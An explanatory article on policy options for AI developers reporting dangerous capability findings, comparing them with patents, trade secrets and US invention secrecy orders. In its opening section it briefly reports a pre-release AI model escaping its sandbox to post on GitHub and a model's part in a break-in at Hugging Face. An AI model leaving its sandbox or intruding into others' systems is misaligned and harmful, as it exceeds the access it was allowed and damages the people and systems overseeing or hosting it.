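# Trading disclosure for protection: how AI developers could report dangerous capability findings without spreading them

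## Why developers might keep dangerous findings to themselves

Some institutions get people to reveal what they know by offering protection in return. An inventor receives a patent in exchange for publicly explaining how a machine works, and a company that confesses to taking part in a cartel may escape the fine. The protection can be an exclusive right, confidentiality, immunity, a lower penalty, credit or payment. These bargains vary a lot in how much information they reveal and how far it spreads.

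Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, test their models before release, partly to find out whether they could help someone do great harm. The developer is usually the first to know the answer and for a time may be the only one. US federal law imposes no general duty to tell anyone. Whether a government or a rival learns of the result depends largely on how much the developer expects disclosure to hurt it.

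### Findings, incidents and flaws

A dangerous capability finding is evidence, usually from a developer's own tests, that an AI model can do something that could cause large-scale harm, such as materially helping someone build a weapon or attack critical systems. No harm needs to have occurred, and the evidence may fall well short of proof. When OpenAI launched its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex in early 2026, it treated the model as "High" in cybersecurity, a rating that brings extra safeguards. OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level but could not rule it out.

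An incident is an event, either actual harm or a near miss. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) described a clear case of harm, a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. It also reported that OpenAI had paused a pre-release model after it escaped its sandbox, a closed test environment, and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, which is closer to a near miss. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists evidence of dangerous capabilities separately from records of harms and near misses. The distinction matters in practice because an incident can trigger one of two reporting deadlines under California's AI safety law, SB 53, while a test result that has hurt nobody triggers neither. As Fortune (2026) summarises the law, companies have 15 days to report when unauthorised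 access to a model or loss of control over it leads to injury or damage, and 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

A flaw, unlike a capability, is a defect in a particular system that somebody can patch. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, classes jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards) as vulnerabilities and puts "capabilities of concern" in a separate category. Once users have installed a patch, news of the flaw loses most of its danger. A dangerous capability has no equivalent fix. The developer can withhold the model or put safeguards around it, but neither step affects other companies' models, which may reach the same ability a few months later.

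Suppose pre-release tests show that a model gives non-experts significant help towards developing a mass-casualty weapon. The developer has not released the model, and no one has been harmed. Security agencies would want to know so that they could strengthen defences before such a model is released. Other developers would also want to know, because their next models may have the same ability.

### What telling gives away

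*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) introduced the term information hazard for the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Three of the many types it lists bear directly on the weapon finding. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as a blueprint. An idea hazard can come from a general idea alone, because a capable person may be able to work out the details, and merely demonstrating that something is possible can make an imitator more likely to succeed. An attention hazard arises when someone points out an especially potent piece of information that is already public, which saves an adversary from having to search for it.

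Test records carry the data hazard. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that detailed transcripts might reveal hazardous information and proposes that companies redact what evaluators do not need. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that techniques for drawing more dangerous capabilities out of a system could also be sensitive to share. Redaction can remove details like these, but it does little about the idea hazard and the attention hazard, which come from the bare statement that a model has a dangerous capability.

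However, Bostrom notes that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire, because an adversary who notices the attempt infers that the secret is valuable. If a developer abruptly cancels a launch and refuses to say why, attentive people can draw conclusions from that. The hazard also depends mainly on who receives the information. Telling an agency that could prepare a defence is very different from telling a person who wants the weapon, though every extra reader makes a leak more likely. A company could also claim that a finding is too dangerous to share when its real worry is commercial, and outsiders cannot easily tell the two motives apart.

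A developer willing to trade its finding for protection faces a problem that the economist Kenneth Arrow described for inventions in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). A buyer, he wrote, cannot know what information is worth until he has it, at which point "he has in effect acquired it without cost". The problem would disappear if the seller kept firm property rights in the use of the information. Arrow thought the law could protect those rights only partly, because any productive use of information reveals some of it and employees carry knowledge from firm to firm. A buyer who cannot inspect the information first may base an offer on the average value of information of that class, which underpays a seller whose information is exceptionally valuable.

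A regulator is in the same position as the buyer. It cannot judge whether a finding deserves immunity or a promise of secrecy until it hears the finding, but a developer that has explained the finding has nothing left to bargain with. The regulator could fix the protection in advance for a whole class of reports, but trivial reports would then get the same protection as grave ones, which is another form of Arrow's averaging problem.

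Arrow's paradox may be weaker here than it looks. In *Arrow's paradox and markets for nonproprietary information*, Leppälä argues that a buyer can know in advance whether information is relevant, but may doubt whether the seller was able to acquire it and will disclose it reliably. This seems right for governments. A security agency knows, without seeing a company's findings, that it wants evidence that a model can help with weapons, but it can't know whether the company tested competently and reported everything it found. Arrow's version better fits dealings between rivals, because a competitor that learns a capability is achievable has already received much of the information's value.

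### The price of a report

Delay is the most visible drawback of reporting a dangerous finding, but only the additional delay that a report causes should count, because developers sometimes delay releases unprompted. AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported in September that Google was withholding its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reported that on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could catch up. The pause was to last six weeks, and CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quoted Amodei as saying he was ready to extend it if he was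 not satisfied with progress by January.

Governments can cause much of developers' reluctance to share dangerous findings. Anthropic launched two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026) recounts that three days later, by Anthropic's account, an export-control directive ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own employees, and it could comply only by disabling both models for every customer. Anthropic understood the government to be worried about a possible jailbreak of Fable 5 and disputed that this justified the order. The episode shows developers with worrying test results how quickly and bluntly the US government can act, although it does not show that disclosure brings punishment, because no report by Anthropic prompted the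 order.

A written report can also be used as evidence against the developer. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, used OpenAI's own "High" rating for GPT-5.3-Codex to argue that the company had broken SB 53. The group said that OpenAI's published safety framework required certain safeguards for a model with that rating, and that OpenAI had not added them. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous. Critics would have had much less evidence against a company that had published no rating.

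The Hugging Face break-in had harsher consequences. Thirteen days after OpenAI disclosed its model's part in it, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 counterparts in other states sent the company a letter that quoted its own post about the incident. They told OpenAI to preserve its records, including those of every current or past test that prompts models to attempt advanced hacking, and to stop running such tests until it could show that it ran them safely. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena three weeks later. OpenAI could hardly have kept the break-in quiet, because according to the letter, Hugging Face had detected it and gone to the FBI before OpenAI worked out that its own model was responsible. But the letter's demands extend beyond the break-in to the tests that produce findings.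 Kolt and colleagues had foreseen a related danger, that a legal duty to disclose test results might deter some developers from testing rigorously.

Developers may also keep findings to themselves for fear of helping rivals. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) observes that details about a company's internal models, such as the share of computing power it devotes to them, can reveal its research strategy. News of a large shift may also push competitors to speed up. The paper recommends publishing summaries and giving the sensitive details privately to regulators or trusted third parties. This reduces what rivals can learn but doesn't eliminate it. Kolt and colleagues add that a developer may hold back simply because it has no assurance that its competitors will disclose as much.

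The damage from bad publicity is harder to estimate. A company that tests more carefully can look more dangerous than its competitors because it has more findings to report. Kolt and colleagues suggest removing the developer's name from some reports, but readers may be able to guess it from the tests described, especially since the industry has so few leading firms. Fear of embarrassment can also affect what evaluators write, and those who expect to see their notes in a newspaper might well write blander ones. Bostrom cites a study of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee, which found that members voiced less dissent after the committee began to publish detailed transcripts.

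The Frontier Model Forum warns that information sharing quickly loses value once participants fear penalties, competitive loss or liability. The Forum represents the companies that would have to do the sharing, so its warning is probably partly self-interested. But the events of 2026 make these fears reasonable.

But a company that stays silent may be found out. Employees talk. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources to describe alarm about unreleased models. Outside evaluators may find the same ability after release, or a victim may find it first, as Hugging Face did. The company would then have to answer for the concealment as well. SB 53 forbids misleading statements about compliance, and the attorneys general told OpenAI not to retaliate against staff who report unlawful or harmful activities. Voluntary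 promises add less pressure than one might expect. In its safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Google DeepMind says only that it will "aim to share relevant information" with governments when a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. A company can stay silent without clearly breaking such a promise.

### When reporting pays

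A simple inequality puts these considerations side by side. It is this reference's own device, much cruder than the models with which economists study offenders who report themselves. The developer reports if

D + l·C + E − B < q·L

The left side is the cost of reporting, where D is the cost of delay, l is the chance of a leak, C is the loss from a leak, E is the expected legal cost of the report, and B is any benefit the recipient grants. The right side is the cost of silence, where q is the chance that concealment is exposed and L is the resulting loss.

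Suppose D = 10, l = 0.1, C = 50, E = 15, B = 0, q = 0.2 and L = 100, in any unit of money. Reporting costs 10 + 5 + 15 = 30 and silence costs 20, so the developer of the hypothetical weapon-capable model doesn't report. A use restriction limits what the recipient may do with a report, for example by barring its use as evidence against the reporter. If such a restriction cuts E from 15 to 3, reporting costs 18 and the developer reports.

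| Change to the starting case | Cost of reporting | Cost of silence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 20 | Silent |
| Use restriction (E = 3) | 18 | 20 | Reports |
| Perfect confidentiality (l = 0) | 25 | 20 | Silent |
| No added delay (D = 0) | 20 | 20 | No gain from reporting |
| Exposure twice as likely (q = 0.4) | 30 | 40 | Reports |

The numbers are invented, and other numbers would favour other remedies, but they illustrate that a real protection can still be too small. In this example, perfect secrecy changes nothing by itself. Raising the chance of exposure works as well as the use restriction, but it works by threat. A developer that expects bad news and fears exposure can also choose not to run the test. The inequality leaves out this option because it applies only once a finding exists.

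The condition also includes only the developer's own gains and losses. If the weapon finding stays hidden and defenders lose months of preparation, most of the harm falls on the people at risk, and L includes only the part that reaches the developer through lawsuits, penalties or lost trust. Similarly, C includes the harm a leak does to the developer but not the harm it might do to everyone else. The condition can therefore predict that a developer will report a finding when it would be better not to, or stay silent when only the developer benefits.

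Disclosures can differ in how much they reveal and to whom. A short warning to one security agency and a full set of test transcripts given to every competitor would both count as disclosing the weapon finding. The warning might be too vague for anyone to act on, while the transcripts could give a careless or hostile reader much of what the developer had hoped to keep out of reach. A developer could also send an agency two vague sentences and claim the full protection. Judging any bargain of this type therefore means asking what the holder of the information discloses, to whom, for what protection, with what enforcement against people who hide or distort, and how far the information spreads afterwards.

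## Patents: publication in exchange for exclusive rights

A patent gives an inventor the exclusive right to an invention for a limited time, and in return the inventor must explain publicly how to make and use it. In 1974 the US Supreme Court wrote that the government pays "the high price of 17 years of exclusive use" for this disclosure, on the assumption that it will stimulate further advances (quoted in Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2022, *Patent Publication and Innovation*). Patent law also has developed rules for dealing with inventors who disclose only two vague sentences and claim full protection.

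### From filing to grant

According to a guide from the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO), an inventor may start with a provisional application, which needs little more than a written description, any necessary drawings and a fee. The office doesn't examine it, and it lapses after 12 months. If the inventor files a full application within that time, it gets the provisional application's filing date for everything the provisional application described. The earlier date matters because since 2013 US law has favoured the first inventor to file.

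A full application contains a description of the invention and a set of claims, which define what the inventor wants to own. The patent office keeps the application confidential until it publishes it, normally 18 months after the earliest filing date. Applications that are no longer pending by then are not published (PolicyRisk, *Confidential Status of Applications; Publication of Patent Applications*), so an inventor can prevent publication by withdrawing before then. An examiner checks that the invention is useful, new and not obvious to a skilled person, and that the description is adequate. A patent generally lasts 20 years from the filing date if the owner pays the maintenance fees.

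The patent gives its owner the right to stop others from making, using or selling the invention in the United States, or importing it, but does not give the owner permission to use it. The owner must enforce that right without the patent office's help, usually by suing. Rivals can read a published application before the patent is granted, so the law lets the owner later claim a reasonable royalty for copying in that interval if the copier had actual notice of the published application and the granted claim is substantially identical to the published one.

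The main test of disclosure in patent law is enablement. The description must allow a person skilled in the field to make and use the invention without "undue experimentation". USPTO's *The Enablement Requirement*, part of its examiners' manual, lists eight factors for judging this, including the breadth of the claims, the predictability of the field and the amount of direction the inventor gives. The test is lenient in that an inventor need not describe a commercially perfected version and may file before building anything.

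But the test gets harder to meet as the claims get broader: "The more one claims," the Supreme Court wrote in 2023, "the more one must enable." The case concerned Amgen, a drug company that had identified 26 antibodies by their amino-acid sequences but claimed every antibody that did the same job of blocking a protein that affects cholesterol levels, a class with millions of members. The Court held those claims invalid.

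*When Juries Don't Matter* (Crouch, 2025) reports that in consecutive weeks of late 2025, the federal appeals court that hears patent cases reversed two jury verdicts for patent holders, worth over $80 million in total, because the patents' descriptions were inadequate. A company facing damages of that size has a strong reason to search the patent for gaps, and it can do so because the patent is public.

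### Keeping the invention secret instead

An inventor can instead keep the invention secret and rely on trade secret law. Kilpatrick Townsend's *Choosing Between Trade Secret and Patent Protection*, a law firm's guide, explains that the owner of a trade secret may be able to stop people in a confidential relationship from revealing it, and others from discovering it by improper means. The owner cannot stop a competitor from working out the same thing independently. But a trade secret has no expiry date, and *The Surprising Virtues of Treating Trade Secrets as IP Rights* (Lemley, 2019) lists lower cost among its advantages over a patent.

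Hegde and colleagues cite two surveys, from 1987 and 2002, which suggest that firms prefer secrecy to patents as a way of securing the returns on their research. In 1974, the Supreme Court had thought that an inventor with a patentable invention was very unlikely to "sit back" and rely on secrecy, a remark that Hall, Helmers and colleagues (2013) cite at the start of their review, *The Choice between Formal and Informal Intellectual Property Protection*.

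Inventors lose little by publishing a design that the product itself reveals. Anyone can take apart a new hinge, for example, whereas a process used only inside a factory may stay secret for decades. Patents therefore tend to attract inventions that would have become public anyway. A dangerous capability finding is more like the factory process, at least while the developer keeps the model to itself.

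According to the USPTO's *Requests for Nonpublication*, applicants can also keep an application secret until the patent issues if they certify at filing that they have not sought and will not seek protection in any country that publishes at 18 months. Hegde and colleagues cite a finding that only about 8% of applicants opt out of publication, and they take this as evidence that applicants prefer disclosure. That reading seems too generous, because opting out means giving up patents in most other large markets, and the inventors who value secrecy most never apply for patents.

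### What readers learn from patents

Scholars have long doubted that anyone learns much from patents. Researchers supposedly find them unreadable and avoid them because knowingly infringing a patent can increase the damages. Ouellette (2012) tested this in *Do Patents Disclose Useful Information?* by surveying 211 researchers in nanotechnology, where patents might be expected to add little to the rich scientific literature.

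In her own summary for IPWatchdog (2013), 64% of respondents had read patents. Of those who read them for scientific rather than legal reasons, 60% found useful technical information. One respondent trusted patents more than papers because academics "purposely remove essential steps". But only 38% of patent readers thought the patents they had read were reproducible, and reproducibility is roughly what enablement is supposed to guarantee. Only three of the 211 respondents seemed to avoid patents for fear of liability, although a reader of the article objected that people with that fear would know not to admit it.

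The survey covers one field and records opinions about reproducibility without testing it. Its results are compatible with less favorable findings, since a researcher who ignores patents most of the time can still find a useful method in one. The Scientist's *Tying Up Science* reported a 2004 survey of biomedical researchers in which only 5% of academic bench scientists regularly checked for patents related to their work.

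Hegde and colleagues studied behaviour rather than opinions. The USPTO used to keep applications secret until grant, which took about three and a half years on average in 2000. A 1999 law required publication at 18 months for most applications filed from 29 November 2000. Twenty-six Nobel laureates wrote to the Senate to oppose the change, arguing that it would harm inventors and stifle new inventions. In their working paper, Hegde and colleagues estimated that the law brought publication forward by about two years on average. They put the figure at about 1.5 years in the journal version (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2023).

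The economists studied 316,563 US applications filed between 1998 and 2003, each with a "twin" application for the same invention at the European Patent Office. The European office had always published at 18 months, so the new law affected only the American twin. Comparing how citations to each twin changed once the law took effect controls for differences in the quality of the inventions. It probably also understates the effect of publication, because the European twin made the invention public with or without the law.

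The figures do not show the effects the laureates feared. After the law, US patents received 14.7% more citations from later patents over ten years, and the average wait for the first few citations fell by 25 to 29%. Highly similar patents became less alike and applicants abandoned fewer applications, which suggests that inventors were duplicating each other's work less. Firms in fields with longer publication delays before the law gained more. A firm with one standard deviation more exposure, equal to publication about 16 months sooner, raised its research spending by 4%.

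Citations are an imperfect sign of learning, since patent examiners and lawyers add many of them. The study also compares early publication with late publication, not with permanent secrecy. Other economists have approached the question of secrecy by studying government orders that withhold patents. The study is still good evidence that published patents spread technical knowledge. That is the purpose of the bargain for most inventions, but a method of building a weapon would do more harm the further it spread.

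### Patents that reveal little

Critics reply that the typical patent explains its invention poorly. Chien, in *Contextualizing Patent Disclosure*, complains of legalese and vague language. Applicants have an incentive to write this way, because they want the broadest claims for the least useful explanation. *Patenting the Unexplained* (2019) adds that even an honest inventor may have little to explain. In its hypothetical example, a researcher finds that penicillin cures stomach ulcers and can describe the dose and the results. She doesn't know why the drug works, and the law doesn't require her to.

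Weak checking makes this worse. Stanford Law School's *Patent Disclosures in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* describes a study in which Ouellette and two co-authors used two patent-drafting tools and ChatGPT-4o to write descriptions of four technologies, two real and two hypothetical. None of the tools produced a workable description of the hypothetical ones, but the descriptions were often plausible enough to satisfy the scrutiny examiners currently apply. Examiners are short of time and tend to focus on whether an invention is new. An agency that granted protection to any plausible report of a dangerous capability would have the same weakness.

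Ouellette replies to the critics that patents exist mainly to encourage people to invent and commercialise, not to secure disclosure. Once society grants the exclusive right, she argues, it may as well ask for a good explanation in return. She suggests obliging patent owners to answer good-faith questions from skilled researchers who cannot reproduce the invention. But the rules can be made too strict. Masur and Ouellette (2025), in *Disclosure Puzzles in Patent Law*, point out that a patent confined to the precise thing its inventor made would be nearly worthless, so nobody would disclose anything to get one.

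### Why a patent would not suit a dangerous finding

Patents are attractive because they hold against everyone in the country, including people who never promised anything, so an inventor can show an invention to a buyer without having to trust the buyer. This comes close to the firm property right that Arrow said would make information safe to sell. *Patent Publication and the Market for Ideas* found that delays in licensing biomedical inventions fell by about 10 months on average after the 1999 law, and that more deals came shortly after publication.

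A patent grants exclusive rights in exchange for publication to everyone. The enablement requirement makes publication more dangerous, because the description must let a skilled person reproduce the finding without undue experimentation. Such a description would contain exactly the details that a responsible developer would redact. A nonpublication request only delays publication until the patent is granted.

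The earlier reporting condition gives a rough estimate of what the developer would lose by publishing. With its invented starting numbers, publication raises the chance of a leak from 0.1 to 1, so the developer loses 10 + 50 + 15 = 75 by reporting and 20 by staying silent. The exclusive right would have to be worth more than 55 to the developer for reporting to be the better choice, and it is hard to see who would pay for a licence.

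Many dangerous capability findings would not be patentable. US patent law covers processes, machines, manufactured articles and compositions of matter, and the courts exclude laws of nature, physical phenomena and abstract ideas. A developer that tests a trained model and finds it can guide a novice towards a weapon has discovered a fact about the model. A new technique for training the model or drawing out the ability might qualify, but a patent on it would not cover other ways to reach the same ability.

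Exclusive rights also would not stop the most dangerous people, because the threat of an infringement suit will not deter someone planning mass murder. The patent would mainly restrict law-abiding companies, possibly including those that wanted to use the technique to test their own models.

Congress reached a similar conclusion about nuclear weapons. Under the Atomic Energy Act, nobody can patent an invention useful solely in an atomic weapon. Anyone who makes an invention useful in producing or using atomic energy must send a complete description to the Atomic Energy Commission, whose functions have since passed to other agencies, within 180 days, unless a patent application already describes it. The Commission must generally keep the report confidential. A person who reports an invention and has no right to a royalty or compensation can apply for an award, which the Commission may grant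 after considering the invention's usefulness, novelty, importance and actual use.

Under this exchange, the inventor still describes the invention in full, but the description is not published. The weakness is that the inventor must report before learning whether the Commission will pay. A legal duty can compel reports despite that uncertainty, but a voluntary scheme would have to rely on the promise of a reward.

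### A date and a promise made in advance

Patents avoid that uncertainty because the statute sets out in advance the rights a valid patent confers, so inventors don't have to reveal an invention to negotiate for them. A regulator could likewise publish the confidentiality and use restrictions that every qualifying report will receive, though Arrow's averaging problem would remain. Patents largely escape that problem because the market sets their value, and a patent on a useless invention earns nothing. Immunity, by contrast, is worth most to the developer with the most to hide, whose report may not be the most useful to defenders.

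A reporting system could borrow the filing date just as easily. The USPTO can record one before anyone evaluates the invention and long before others can read about it. An agency could date confidential reports in the same way, so that a developer who stayed quiet while defenders prepared could later prove that it had the result first, much as physicists kept their original dates on papers they held back. That would remove one reason to publish quickly. But the date would also show when the company knew of the danger, and a prosecutor might use that as evidence if the company released the model anyway. Developers would probably want a restriction on how the report could be used before they agreed to have it dated.

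An agency would also need its own version of the enablement requirement. Perhaps a report would have to let a competent evaluator repeat the test, and protection would cover only what the report describes. This would be harder to enforce than in patent law, where competitors expose weak patents because they can read them and profit from defeating them. No competitor would see a confidential report, so the agency would have to employ people capable of checking it.

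## Secrecy orders on inventions

The US government can turn a patent application into a confidential report by issuing a secrecy order, whether or not the inventor agrees. The order forbids the inventor to disclose the invention and withholds the patent. The first such orders date from the First World War, and Congress revived them in 1940. According to *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor, 2026), Congress made the power to issue them permanent in the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 because the coming peace treaty with Japan would have ended the wartime orders and released the inventions under them. An inventor under an order loses the exclusive right normally granted in exchange for disclosure and gets a right to claim compensation instead.

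### From application to order

USPTO staff first screen incoming applications, including provisional ones, for inventions that might matter to national security. IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025) cites a court filing in which the union said that only 25 of nearly 9,000 examiners do this screening, alongside their other duties, and that they spend little more than two minutes on each application. The union was arguing that national security is not a main function of the office, so it had reason to understate this work.

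The screeners use a list of sensitive technologies, and the current list is classified. According to Nestor, a 1971 version released under freedom-of-information law included chemical warfare agents, but also solar generators and inflatable boats. People inventing generators or boats would have had little reason to expect a secrecy order.

If publication "might" harm national security, the Commissioner of Patents must show the application to the defence agencies, chiefly the Departments of Defense and Energy. Everyone who reads it signs a dated acknowledgement, which stays in the file. Under the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country* (2017), the chapter that contains the Act, the Commissioner must issue a secrecy order if an agency then concludes that publication "would" be detrimental. When the government has a property interest in the invention,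 the agency need only conclude that publication "might" be detrimental.

A secrecy order covers the invention in any form, so the inventor cannot withdraw the application and publish a paper instead. USPTO's *Secrecy Orders*, part of its examiners' manual, describes three types. The mildest controls exports and lets the inventor apply for patents in certain allied countries. Another requires the inventor to handle the invention like other classified material. The third, a general order, bars disclosure to anyone without the Commissioner's written consent, although it often comes with a permit that relaxes the ban.

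An inventor who has already told a US citizen in the United States about the invention must warn that person of the order and the penalties. If the listener was a foreigner, the inventor must not mention the order and must instead report the conversation to USPTO. The manual gives no reason, but a listener who heard about the order would learn that the US government considers the information valuable, which is the attention hazard that Bostrom described.

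Examiners with security clearances still assess the application in a secure location. If the invention qualifies for a patent, the USPTO notifies the inventor and suspends the application until the order ends. An order lasts one year, and the Commissioner must renew it whenever the agency affirms that the national interest still requires secrecy. The number of renewals is unlimited. Orders in effect during a war last until a year after hostilities end, and those in effect during a declared national emergency last until six months after the emergency ends.

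The Act also stops inventors from avoiding review by filing abroad. Anyone who makes an invention in the United States needs a licence to seek a foreign patent until six months after filing at home, and filing abroad without one usually forfeits the US patent. Under the U.S. Code's *Penalty* section, wilfully breaking a secrecy order or the foreign-filing rule can bring a fine of up to $10,000, up to two years in prison, or both. If the inventor discloses the invention, the Commissioner may also treat it as abandoned, and the inventor then loses all claims against the government, including for compensation.

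An inventor who objects to a secrecy order must first petition USPTO, which forwards the petition for decision to the defence agency that requested the order. If the agency refuses, the inventor has 60 days to appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. USPTO estimated in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) that it would receive only five petitions a year to rescind an order and 20 to modify one or permit disclosure.

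### How many orders exist

The table gives the Patent Office's counts for the five fiscal years to 2024, taken from *Invention Secrecy Activity* by the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group. "John Doe" orders are those imposed on private inventors, who work without government sponsorship.

| Fiscal year | In force at year's end | New | Rescinded | New "John Doe" orders |
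|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |

The video *Your patent sucks* gives 6,543 secrecy orders in force and 18 John Doe orders for fiscal 2025. The number in force exactly fits reports of 102 new orders and 30 rescissions that year, but the Patent Office series published by the Federation stops at 2024.

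New secrecy orders nearly tripled in 2024 to 356, of which the Navy and Air Force sponsored 281. The figures do not show why the number rose. The yearly review appears to end few orders. Even in 2024, which had the most rescissions of the five years, agencies rescinded fewer than one in 150 of the orders in force at the start of the year.

Most orders fall on inventions from government laboratories and contractors, a pattern the Federation of American Scientists (2016) described as the government "silencing itself". Private inventors received only 76 of the 674 new orders from 2020 to 2024, or about 15 a year. The USPTO receives roughly 600,000 applications a year, so an ordinary inventor is very unlikely to receive an order, though the chance is much higher for somebody working on missile guidance or codebreaking.

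### The Davida order and the option of publishing

In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received a secrecy order on his patent application for a cipher device. The university protested publicly, and the government withdrew the order within months. Most inventors don't have a university to protest for them. Frank Cassell, an assistant chancellor at the university, later questioned at a congressional hearing whether the executive branch should be able to stop a citizen from publishing.

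The dispute exposed a large gap in the Act, which still covers only people who apply for a patent. Nestor quotes the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US codebreaking agency, who said in 1979 that the government would not have considered an order if the inventor had sent the work to a scholarly journal instead. Cryptographers and the NSA soon tried voluntary review of papers before publication. A House committee complained in 1980 that inventors outside the defence sector had to choose between publishing their ideas without owning them and risking government confiscation.

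Nestor argues that the gap has since widened. US law gives inventors a year after they disclose an invention to file for a patent, and the reform that took effect in 2013 extended this protection to more kinds of disclosure, especially abroad. An inventor can therefore publish first, which makes an order unlikely, and still get a US patent. A law meant to contain dangerous knowledge should not make publishing safer than filing. Nestor does not say how many inventors have used this tactic, and those who do can lose patent rights in countries with stricter rules.

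### Compensation that inventors struggle to collect

An inventor can claim compensation only after the USPTO gives notice that the application would be ready to become a patent if not for the order. The inventor then applies to the agency that requested the order, for the damage the order caused, for any government use of the invention, or for both. If they can't agree on a full settlement, the agency may pay up to 75% of what it considers fair. For example, if the agency values the damage at $1 million and the inventor values it at $3 million, the agency may pay up to $750,000, and the inventor can sue for the rest.

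An inventor can also skip the agency and sue in the Court of Federal Claims, but only after receiving the patent, which can't happen until the order ends. That may take decades, and some inventions may never be patented. When the Federation of American Scientists (2018) asked whether anyone had patented the inventions released from secrecy that year, USPTO had no record of any such patents. The question came soon after the releases, so some patents may have followed.

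In its 1980 report, the House committee called the right to compensation "more illusory than real". Nestor agrees, mainly because inventors find it very hard to prove that they would have made a profit. An invention that nobody could advertise or sell has no sales record. The government can also invoke the state secrets privilege to keep evidence out of court or end the case altogether. In *Halpern v. United States* (1958), a federal appeals court allowed for a closed trial while an order remains in force, but only where this carries no serious risk of revealing military secrets.

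In *Damnjanovic v. Department of the Air Force* (2015), the inventors of a defence for aircraft against heat-seeking missiles sought compensation and argued that the secrecy order on their invention had violated their freedom of speech. By then the government had lifted the order, which the inventors had obeyed while it was in force. The Air Force persuaded the court that the restriction was therefore a past injury and that the inventors had no standing to bring the free-speech claim.

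*Farag v. DTRA* (2007) involved the reverse problem, an inventor who wanted a secrecy order and couldn't get one. He had invented a process for separating uranium isotopes, which he said could serve peaceful purposes or make nuclear bombs. When the Departments of Defense and Energy refused his request, he sued to force them to restrict publication, and later added a demand for $500 million. The court found that he lacked standing because the danger from someone reading his application was "too remote and generalized." He may have been wrong about the danger, but an inventor who sincerely wants an invention kept secret can't count on the government to use the Act to do it.

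### What wartime secrecy did to invention

The best evidence on the effects of secrecy orders comes from the Second World War, when the government used them far more often. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, estimates that the Patent Office issued about 11,200 orders, covering roughly one in 25 patents filed. From 2005 to 2015 the rate was about one in 5,000 applications. The wartime orders covered many fields, including radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. On 30 November 1945 the office cancelled nearly all remaining orders, except those on atomic research and others that agencies asked to keep.

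Gross, an economist, identified 8,475 of the secret applications in government archives, of which 6,353 had become patents by 1979. He excluded those from the Manhattan Project. He first compared firms' patenting before and after the war by the share of their wartime applications that the government had made secret. Firms with higher shares were more likely to stop patenting in the affected technologies, and the difference lasted until at least 1960. The effect came mainly from small firms and firms without contracts with the government's wartime research agency.

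Patent records cannot show whether these firms invented less or merely stopped filing. Gross leans towards the first explanation, because large firms should have reacted more strongly if firms had only switched to trade secrets. But he also warns that firms may avoid patents to escape the risk of an order. Officials had the same worry in August 1945, when they discussed whether a peacetime programme would lead inventors to hide their work.

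Gross used the mass cancellation to measure how secrecy affected other inventors. An invention filed in 1940 could stay secret for five years, but one filed in early 1945 for less than a year. He compared secret patents with others of the same technology class and filing year, then checked how the gap changed over the war. Among firms without wartime research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a later citation than those filed in 1940. He found no detectable effect for contractors, who could ask permission to share secret inventions with suppliers.

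The loss was mostly temporary. Patents with shorter periods of secrecy drew more citations from inventions filed three or four years later, but the difference then faded, which suggests secrecy delayed follow-on work without ending whole lines of research. Gross found a similar pattern in the catalogues of Du Pont, then the largest US chemical manufacturer. He searched them for 572 chemical word stems that first appeared in wartime patent titles. Almost none of the stems from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions, compared with about 10% of stems from patents that officials never considered for secrecy. By 1949 there was no significant difference.

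The orders also seem to have kept the technology out of print. New technical words from secret patents suddenly became more common in books in 1945, when secrecy ended, while words from patents that officials had considered for secrecy but left open did not. This is fairly good evidence that the orders prevented publication. It is weaker evidence that they kept secrets from the enemy, because spies could get information from unpublished sources and other wartime security measures were in force.

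De Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri studied more recent orders. They compared patents that had been under secrecy orders with similar patents that had not, and found considerably less follow-on invention after the secret ones, even once secrecy had ended. Agencies choose inventions for their military importance, so the two groups may differ in ways that matching can't rule out. But two different methods gave similar results, and both results are consistent with evidence that publishing patents earlier helps later inventors.

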